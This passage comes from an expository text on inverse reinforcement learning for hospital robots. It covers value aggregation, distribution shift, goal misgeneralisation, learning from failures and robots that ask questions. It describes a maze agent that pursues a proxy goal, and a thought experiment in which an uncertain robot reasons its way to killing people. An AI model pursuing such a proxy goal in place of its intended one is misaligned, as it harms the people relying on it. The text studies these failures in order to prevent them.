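Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) later relaxed the assumption a little in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They let each person have their own understanding of a value and looked for the shared one that best fits them all. They measured the fit by *coherence*, which is 1 minus the average share of comparisons on which people disagree with the shared understanding.

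Their program also groups people who have similar weights. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* that a single set of weights can misrepresent the diversity within a society. Giving each person a separate set represents everyone but doesn't show what people have in common.

Maximising coherence favours the majority's understanding. Suppose seven nurses share Ruth's idea of dignity and three share Daniel's, and the two ideas conflict in 40 per cent of comparisons. Coherence is 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88 if the program adopts Ruth's idea and 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.72 if it adopts Daniel's, so it will adopt Ruth's. It may then infer from Daniel's conduct that he cares little about dignity, even though he sent the family home for the sake of the patient's dignity.

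The published tests don't show how the method would handle such a dispute, because all the simulated agents shared one understanding of each value. The coherence scores, which reflect how well the program recovered that shared understanding, were above 0.95 for both firefighting values. In a driving simulation, they were about 0.88 for safety and for achievement (reaching the destination), but only 0.75 for comfort.

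A simpler remedy is to split the value in two. If designers list "having family near" and "not being seen in a bad state" separately, Ruth and Daniel differ only in their weights, and MORAL could then be used. But someone has to notice that the nurses mean different things, and the easiest way to find out is to ask them for their reasons.

### Switching between policies

A robot can also keep two policies separate and switch between them. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues did this in the IBM Research-led Pac-Man experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik criticise (*Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, 2018).

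The policy trained to score points averaged 1,676 points a game. The policy learned from demonstrations of leaving ghosts alone averaged 1,269 points and ate an average of 0.03 ghosts a game. At each step, a third program, the *orchestrator*, chose which of the two policies to follow, based on the distance to the nearest frightened ghost. Its reward weighted the reward inferred from the demonstrations by λ and the game's reward by 1 − λ.

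At moderate values of λ, the orchestrator learned to follow the points policy until the ghosts became frightened, and then the cautious policy until they recovered. Pac-Man can eat ghosts only while they are frightened, so playing for points the rest of the time could not lead it to eat one. An observer could also see which policy was in control at any moment. This transparency was the researchers' main reason for switching between policies instead of blending rewards. Peschl and colleagues acknowledge that MORAL gives up some of it to find better trade-offs.

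The result changed sharply over a narrow range of λ. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below, and almost none when it was above 0.22. If a hospital slightly adjusted the weight on a nurse's values, the robot's behaviour might therefore stay the same or reverse.

The experiment combined a task with one kind of demonstration, so it didn't test switching between exemplars. If a robot switched between accurate copies of Ruth's and Daniel's policies, each action would be one that Ruth or Daniel might take, but the sequence could still be bad. The robot might treat a family in a way neither nurse would, by letting them in, as Ruth would, and asking them to leave ten minutes later, as Daniel would if he found them there.

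### Who sets the weights?

In each of these methods, somebody decides how much each demonstrator counts. When a learner matches averages, whoever chose the demonstrators decides, since two nurses like Ruth will outweigh one like Daniel. In MORAL, the person who answers the questions decides, and with the orchestrator, it is the user who sets λ.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts how researchers have used a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue for combining people's values in a weighted sum. If each person and the AI system have consistent preferences about uncertain outcomes, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and the paper also examines practical, political and foundational limits to this kind of aggregation.

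IRL makes the weights harder to set because it can't fix a common scale for different people's rewards. Multiplying Ruth's reward by ten would not change her predicted conduct, but it would make her count ten times as much when the rewards are added together. MORAL's division by each learner's own score sets one possible scale, but we can't tell from the recordings whether it is the fair one.

Voting methods can avoid this problem by using only the order in which people rank the options. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts several of them to choosing a policy for people with different rewards. A robot has infinitely many possible policies, so nobody can list them in order. Instead, a person's ranking of a policy can depend on the volume of the space of possible behaviour that the person likes less. This makes it possible to use methods such as approval voting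 and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The hospital would still have to decide who votes and which method to use.

A compromise between two exemplars may not be exemplary. Letting one relative stay is a good compromise, and perhaps better than what either nurse did. But suppose a patient asks whether she is dying. Ruth answers honestly at once, while Daniel promises that the doctor will talk to her in the morning and makes sure it happens. A robot that gave half an answer would do worse than either nurse. So would a robot that matched their average behaviour by answering every second patient and referring the others to the doctor.

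Aristotle thought virtue lies in a mean between extremes, but he warned that this mean is not an arithmetic average. If ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer won't automatically order six. The right amount depends on the athlete, and a weighted sum of features captures that only if the features describe what matters about the case.

Zagzebski's definition of a right act suggests checking a compromise by showing it to the exemplars and asking whether they think the balance of reasons favours it. Ruth and Daniel might also say that they find each other's approach perfectly acceptable. The robot could then follow either nurse consistently, without averaging the two. If each thinks the other is wrong, the hospital will have to choose one approach and should tell patients and their families which it has chosen.

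## Why learned values may fail in new situations

Even after a hospital has decided whose values its robot should learn, the robot will encounter wards and emergencies that don't appear in the recordings of those people. Researchers expect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to handle this *distribution shift* better than copying people's actions does, because IRL learns a reward function, which can score any situation that has the same features.

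This works only under certain conditions. The recordings need enough variety to fix the weights, the list of features has to include whatever mattered to the demonstrator, and the robot has to know what its own actions will lead to in the new place. So a robot can go wrong in at least four ways:

- It meets a situation unlike any that people demonstrated.
- Two features always occurred together in the recordings, and now they come apart.
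- The demonstrator cared about something for which the model has no feature.
- The same action now has different results, because the building has changed or because the robot's body differs from the demonstrator's.

Filming the same porter in the same corridor for another year would do little about any of these.

### Situations that nobody demonstrated

The porter in the earlier calculation would walk about 5.2 extra minutes to avoid disturbing one sleeping patient. Suppose a robot with this weight has to choose between crossing a ward of 30 sleeping patients and going round the outside of the building. It multiplies 5.2 by 30 and accepts a detour of up to 156 minutes, even though the blood sample would spoil in that time. The porter never faced such a choice and would probably have walked through quietly. The robot still calculates an exact answer, and nothing in the calculation warns that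 the situation is outside the range it learned from.

An ordinary reinforcement learner fills such gaps by trying things out. Arnold and colleagues point out that this may be unwise or impossible in ethics, since a robot might stab someone before learning that it shouldn't. An IRL learner can watch others instead, but it can't control which situations and behaviour it sees. They add that this is why people have norms. People who share a norm against stabbing don't need to experience a stabbing to know that it is forbidden.

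Good exemplars widen the gap in the recordings because they avoid harmful actions. An admired nurse never hits a patient, so no recording shows it. Maximum-entropy IRL can still infer a penalty for hitting if the designers listed it as a possible action and gave it a feature, because the nurse does it less often than chance would predict. But the designers can't tell from the recordings how large the penalty should be, because the nurse never had anything to gain by hitting a patient.

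A stated norm can close this kind of gap quickly. In an example from Arnold and colleagues, a robot on a grid of nine squares can finish at either of two goals, and the nearer one may carry the higher reward. Once the programmers forbid the nearer goal, the robot learns a route to the other without having to visit the forbidden one. Norms can also fail in unforeseen situations, as a rule never to wake a patient would in a fire.

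### Features that always occurred together

Suppose the patient sleeps in a side room on the short route instead of on a trolley. Nurses close the door whenever the patient falls asleep and open it when the patient wakes. The designers have listed both "patient asleep" and "door closed" as features. The porter again takes the quiet route nine times in ten, although it is three minutes longer.

With the consistency b set to 1, the penalties for the two features must add up to about 5.2, but the recordings don't show how to divide that total between them. The porter may care about sleep, or may have learned to keep away from closed rooms because doctors examine people in them.

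One night a nurse forgets to close the door while the patient is asleep. Only the penalty linked to the patient being asleep now applies, so the odds of taking the quiet route are exp(w − 3), where w is that penalty.

| Penalty for sleep | Penalty for closed door | Quiet route chosen when the door is open |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 0 | 90% |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 40% |
| 0 | 5.2 | 5% |

All three rows fit the recordings perfectly. The patient is easier to wake with the door open, but a robot that learned the values in the last row would nearly always go past. A robot that always plans the best route would also go past under the middle row, because avoiding a penalty of 2.6 isn't worth three minutes of walking.

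A simple program that starts both penalties at zero would arrive at the middle row. The two features have the same value on every trip, so the program would change both penalties by the same amount at every step. They would stay equal even after a thousand more nights like these. Adding a few nights when the door was open, or was closed on an empty room, would start to separate them.

### Right reward, wrong goal

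Even a robot with the correct reward can learn to pursue the wrong thing. The robot still has to learn a policy from the reward that IRL produces, usually by practising in many situations, and those situations can contain the same kind of coincidence as the recordings.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that learns to run to that corner does well. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still runs to the corner just as skilfully, but finds no cheese there. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a policy stays capable but acts as if it had a different goal. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, which leads to much the same behaviour as the true goal in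 most training situations but very different behaviour in some new ones.

Berberich and Diepold quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is what they want and not "a colorful imitation of it". In the maze, the designers put in the right purpose, but training could still give the machine a different one that only resembles it.

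This happens because ordinary training maximises average reward and stops when the average is good enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of 200, and the most a mouse can earn in any maze is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner falls short of the best average by at most 0.005. If training has a tolerance of 0.01, meaning it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it can stop with this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal when the share of mazes where the two goals lead to different behaviour is no larger than the tolerance. The theorem does not show how often this will happen.

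One proposal is to train the policy to minimize *regret*, which is the best expected reward any policy could get in a maze minus what the current policy gets. A second program, the adversary, searches for mazes where the mouse's regret is high, and the mouse trains on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high only in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps supplying such mazes. In the ideal case, a policy that keeps its worst regret within a small margin of the minimum will come within that margin of the best reward, whatever mix of mazes it meets later.

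In the experiments, the share of mazes that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. When mazes were drawn at random from a fixed mix, the mouse pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10 per cent in two of the three games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares.

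The best version worked in every game at every share above zero, but it needed an exact solver to find the highest possible reward in each maze. Without a solver, the program has to estimate this reward from the mouse's past successes. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, these estimates were so misleading that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

A robot that learns from exemplars may also learn the wrong reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward even in the rare mazes, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong there. In the hospital, an adversary might well find the case of the sleeper behind the open door. But if IRL has attached the whole penalty to the door, the robot would earn a high reward for walking past, and extra practice would only make it repeat the mistake more reliably.

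### Features missing from the model

Suppose the porter avoids the short route because a patient there has an infection that could spread to other wards. The designers included travel time and sleeping patients in the reward features but not infection, and this patient happens to sleep most of the time. IRL will therefore attribute the detours to concern for sleep. On another ward, where the infectious patient is awake, the robot will take the short route past that patient and may carry the infection to its next stop.

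More varied recordings helped with the door because the model already included the right feature. Here the model has no feature for infection, so more variety would only make the porter look erratic. The recordings would show the porter avoiding some patients who were awake and passing some who were asleep, and fitting the model to them would lower b. The porter might then seem not to care very much about anything.

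A neural network that learns its own features from camera images might do better, since it could detect the yellow warning sign on the infectious patient's door. But this would replace the missing feature with a confounded one, because the network could link the risk of infection to the color yellow. The robot might then walk past a red warning sign in another hospital.

### A different building or a different body

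What a robot should do depends on its own abilities as well as on the inferred reward. By the earlier calculation, if walking past wakes the patient only one time in five, the porter's conduct implies a penalty of about 26 for each patient woken. A robot with a noisy motor might wake the patient every time. To act on the porter's values, it should accept a detour of up to 26 minutes, five times as long as the porter would.

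The robot will let patients sleep as the porter would only if the designers chose "patients woken" as the feature and gave the robot data on its own noise. If they chose "patients passed", the penalty is 5.2 however noisy the robot is, and it will wake people whom the porter would have let sleep.

The reward itself may also be wrong in ways that show up only after a move. Demonstrations in one building leave many rewards open, and some of them agree with the true one only while actions keep leading to the same places. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a second expert removes this ambiguity. The second expert has the same reward as the first but works where actions have different results. The argument goes as follows:

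1. The first expert's policy π¹ fixes the reward except for one unknown number v¹(s) for each state, the value of being there.
2. The second expert's policy π² does the same, with its own unknowns v²(s).
3. Both expressions describe the same reward, so for every state s and action a they must be equal:

   λ log π¹(a | s) + v¹(s) − γ₁E₁[v¹(s′)] = λ log π²(a | s) + v²(s) − γ₂E₂[v²(s′)]

Here λ measures how much the experts vary their actions, and E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in each expert's surroundings.
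4. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy, so one degree of freedom always remains. The equations determine everything else if and only if their matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

In one test with 18 states and five actions, this gave 90 equations for 36 unknowns. The rank was 35 in each of 100 random trials, so two experts were enough. On a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough when one's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40 per cent of the time and the other's did so 20 per cent of the time. Two experts in the same environment were also enough if one cared more about the future than the other.

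Rolland and colleagues also found that the reward stays ambiguous, no matter how many experts we observe, if the state includes something that nobody influences and that depends only on its own past, such as the weather. This ambiguity matters little, because adding five points to the reward whenever it rains changes nobody's choices.

A robot can often manage without knowing the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if watching another expert in the new place would add no information, any reward that fits the old experts will produce the best policy there. In a grid where wind pushed the agent around, four experts in different winds were enough to train good policies for other wind patterns, and a fifth expert added nothing.

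These results assume that the experts share one reward, so they would not apply to two nurses who disagree, like Ruth and Daniel. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert whose surroundings change. For example, a hospital could record a porter before a lift breaks down and again once the porter has got used to the new routes.

They also assume that the learner knows each expert's complete policy. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) extends the analysis to learning from demonstrations. It shows that rewards learned from two experts can transfer to any surroundings if the experts' own surroundings differ enough, whereas its condition for a single expert covers only small changes. So a robot that learned in one hospital might cope with a relocated vending machine, but the theory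 gives less reason to expect that it would cope in a different hospital.

#### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues proposed a way to get a transferable reward from a single environment in 2018. In their method, adversarial IRL, which MORAL also uses, the network that tells the expert's recordings from the learner's attempts has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms with h have the form of potential-based shaping, so they don't change the best policy. The function h is meant to absorb whatever is specific to the building, leaving g to represent what the expert wants. Engineers then keep g and discard h. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a condition about which states lead to which, g should match the true reward apart from a constant.

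Later researchers complained that the method imitated experts poorly, that its rewards transferred poorly, and that the proof was too idealised. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) replied to all three complaints in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They improved the imitation by training the policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards varied actions as well as success. They then proved that this makes transfer worse, because the recovered reward gains a term that depends on how the expert's policy behaves in the old environment, and that term carries over to the new one. They propose inferring the reward with a more standard algorithm and using soft actor-critic only afterwards, in the new environment.

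Zhang and colleagues also found a three-state world that satisfies the original condition but where the method can't recover the reward. They replaced the condition with one about the rank of the table of transitions. They admit nobody can check the new condition when the dynamics are unknown, but they expect it to hold in practice. It can't be enough by itself, because the table could have the required rank even if every action had the same result, and then the expert's choices would give no evidence about which states the expert preferred.

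*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes another hybrid and describes a competing approach that adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations.

Restricting rewards to states is a serious limitation for ethics. A patient may learn of a relative's death from a doctor who sits down beside her or from two porters gossiping in the lift. She ends up equally well informed either way, so a reward that depends only on the resulting state may miss the difference in how she was told.

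#### Choosing where to watch

As Arnold and colleagues complain, the learner in standard IRL can't choose what it observes, but newer methods relax this limitation. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the learner picks the environment for the expert's next demonstration. After each demonstration, the learner estimates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter in the other environments.

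They tested the method in small random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the shortfall from the best possible score in the worst of these environments, multiplied by 100. In the "even" sets, the training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree. In the "uneven" sets, some were near duplicates and others were unlike any of the rest.

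| Learner | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copying, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Copying designed for varied environments | 4.9 | 24.5 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, environments chosen by the learner | 2.9 | 12.6 |

The top two rows don't fit the usual argument for IRL. With demonstrations from one environment, inferring a reward gave worse results than copying. IRL did much better with demonstrations from varied environments, and in the uneven sets the results depended a good deal on which environments were included.

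The test put IRL at a disadvantage because Villin and colleagues gave every combination of state and action its own feature, so the learner couldn't apply what it learned in one state to similar states. It might learn more from a single building if it used meaningful features, such as minutes and patients woken, but someone would have to choose those features correctly.

In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The first learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered aimlessly in these, which showed that it didn't care which of the ordinary squares it stood on. Watching a porter with nothing to deliver might similarly show whether the porter simply likes the quiet corridor.

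Villin and colleagues also proved a limit on how much choosing environments can help. Part of the learner's error in a new environment shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that can't be learned in any of the available environments, so more demonstrations don't reduce it. For example, if no ward in the hospital has ever had an open door beside someone sleeping, the learner can't find out whether the door matters, whichever wards it chooses.

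### Learning from failures

Exemplars rarely show what is forbidden, so someone else could demonstrate it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) gave a learner one set of recordings labelled as successes and another labelled as failures. The learner aims to match the average features of the successes and avoid those of the failures.

Each feature gets two weights, which the program adds together. It adjusts the first by the usual gradual method until the learner matches the successes. The second has a direct formula:

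w_F = (learner's average − average in the failures) / λ

Suppose the people in the failed recordings disturb one patient per trip, the learner currently disturbs 0.1, and λ is 0.5. Then w_F is (0.1 − 1) / 0.5 = −1.8, which adds a further penalty for disturbing patients. If the failures are similar to the learner's conduct on another feature, such as time taken, that feature's weight stays near zero. This matters because a failed run is seldom wrong in every way, and the label doesn't show which part was wrong.

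Shiarlis and colleagues tried the method on a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets someone visit a room remotely. An expert made 47 successful recordings by driving it up to one person while politely avoiding another. For safety, they recorded the 59 failures in a simulator, by deliberately running into people, following them or standing right next to them.

Nobody knows the true reward for politeness, so the researchers ran ordinary IRL on each set of recordings and treated the results as the true rewards for good and bad driving. They generated new demonstrations from these rewards and compared the learners on them. The learner that also saw failures scored substantially better on the reward for good driving and about the same on the reward for bad driving.

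A simpler simulation suggests why failed runs help. The successful runs gave ordinary IRL little information about the area around an obstacle, so it learned a flat reward there. The new method learned that the area was bad, and it kept its advantage when the successful runs started from 2,000 positions and the failed runs from only five.

This is encouraging for ethics, where a few bad examples might be easier to produce than many good ones. Recordings of the thief in ShopWorld would be useful for training if somebody labelled them as theft. But the experiments tested new starting positions in the same kind of room, which is a mild distribution shift. The people labelling the examples must also already know what counts as a failure, and they may not think to demonstrate the failures that matter most.

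### Simulating rare emergencies

Designers could record how a good nurse decides whom to move first in a simulated hospital fire, since staging a real one would be too dangerous. This would give them at least some evidence in place of guesswork.

Using a simulator also causes a distribution shift. The nurse knows that nobody will die, the smoke doesn't sting, and the simulated patients panic in the way a programmer thought realistic. A nurse who calmly goes back for a third patient in the simulator might not, and perhaps should not, do so in a burning building. IRL would then infer the nurse's tolerance for risk from choices that involved no real danger.

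Simulations can also make emergencies too common. To give the robot enough practice, designers might put a fire in every third simulated shift. A correct reward wouldn't depend on how common fires are, but the part of the robot that interprets camera images might start to mistake burnt toast for a fire. Designers could reduce these problems by comparing how the nurse acts in the simulator and in the hospital's fire drills, though people may also act differently in a drill than in a real fire.

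Practice in the simulator might also make a robot good only at simulated fires, much as the mouse learned to run to the corner. A hospital that has trained a robot on simulated fires therefore shouldn't judge it by how well it handles more simulated fires.

### Asking when unsure

A robot that doesn't know whether the porter cares about sleep or doors could ask. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) showed how a robot can use ordinary planning to decide when to ask. They treat the correct ethical reward as a hidden fact about the world. The robot assigns a probability to each possibility and plans to maximise its expected reward, taking into account what it might learn along the way.

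Their simplest example, taken from Armstrong, is deliberately absurd. A robot assigns equal probability to baking cakes being right and to killing people being right. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is right, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is right. The expected value is 0.5 for baking and 1.5 for killing. If the robot first asks which is right and then does it, the expected value is 2 (half of 1 plus half of 3), so it asks.

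If nobody is there to answer, though, the same reasoning leads the robot to kill. The safety of planning under uncertainty depends on the possibilities the robot starts with and the probabilities it initially assigns to them.

Asking can also lose more value than the answer adds. In another example, an owner wants a robot to fetch something from a burning room, and the robot doesn't know whether the owner values the object or the robot more. The long route is worth 5.7 in either case. The short route through the fire is worth 6.5 if the owner values the object more and −11 if not. Asking a question subtracts 0.5.

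Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but their figures don't quite support this. If both preferences are equally likely, asking is worth 5.6 (ignoring the discount), slightly less than taking the long way without asking. Asking is best only if the robot is between about 63 and 97 per cent sure that the owner prefers the object.

They see an advantage in this sensitivity to possible harm. A robot that plans this way would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because the possible harm outweighs the value of the information. This holds as long as the robot already suspects that the experiments might be wrong.

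These examples don't explain how a robot can identify what to ask about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this with a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a table. A person demonstrating the task concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

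In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ is a feature, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. The porter had a single consistency b for everything, whereas here each feature has its own. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ drops out of the formula and could be anything.

The robot looks for such features by checking how much each one varies between demonstrations. A cup that stays upright every time suggests that the person was controlling its angle, while widely varying distances from the laptop suggest that the person was not controlling the distance. To judge how much variation is normal, the robot compares it with that of simulated demonstrators who do or don't care about each feature. The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more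 demonstrations that focus on it. It gives the new demonstrations more weight when learning about that feature and the old ones more weight when learning about the rest.

In simulation, this method needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover good rewards than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real arm by hand. On a scale where 1 covers the whole range of possible rewards, the learned behaviour improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed people what it had learned. People who had watched the robot's attempt often misjudged what was wrong with it.

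The gains were small, and much of the benefit came from the robot having information about what the new demonstrations were meant to show. Without the adjusted influence, naming the feature also led to a decline of 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The study also made the robot's task easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers picked the neglected feature and the robot always named the right one. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

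The method wouldn't detect the problem with the door. "Patient asleep" and "door closed" vary together, so their scatter can't show which one the porter had in mind. A feature that never changed during the demonstrations could even look carefully controlled, and then the robot wouldn't ask about it. A robot that compared the rewards still consistent with the recordings would do better, because it could find that they lead to different routes past an open door and ask the porter which is right. It should ask on a quiet night, since there may be no time during an emergency.

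Infection is harder, because a robot can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list. Merker and colleagues supply the list in advance and use a language model to remove irrelevant features, but this step can't add missing ones. The porter could supply the missing feature if the robot asked an open question, such as why the porter took the longer route, and could use an answer that its designers didn't expect.
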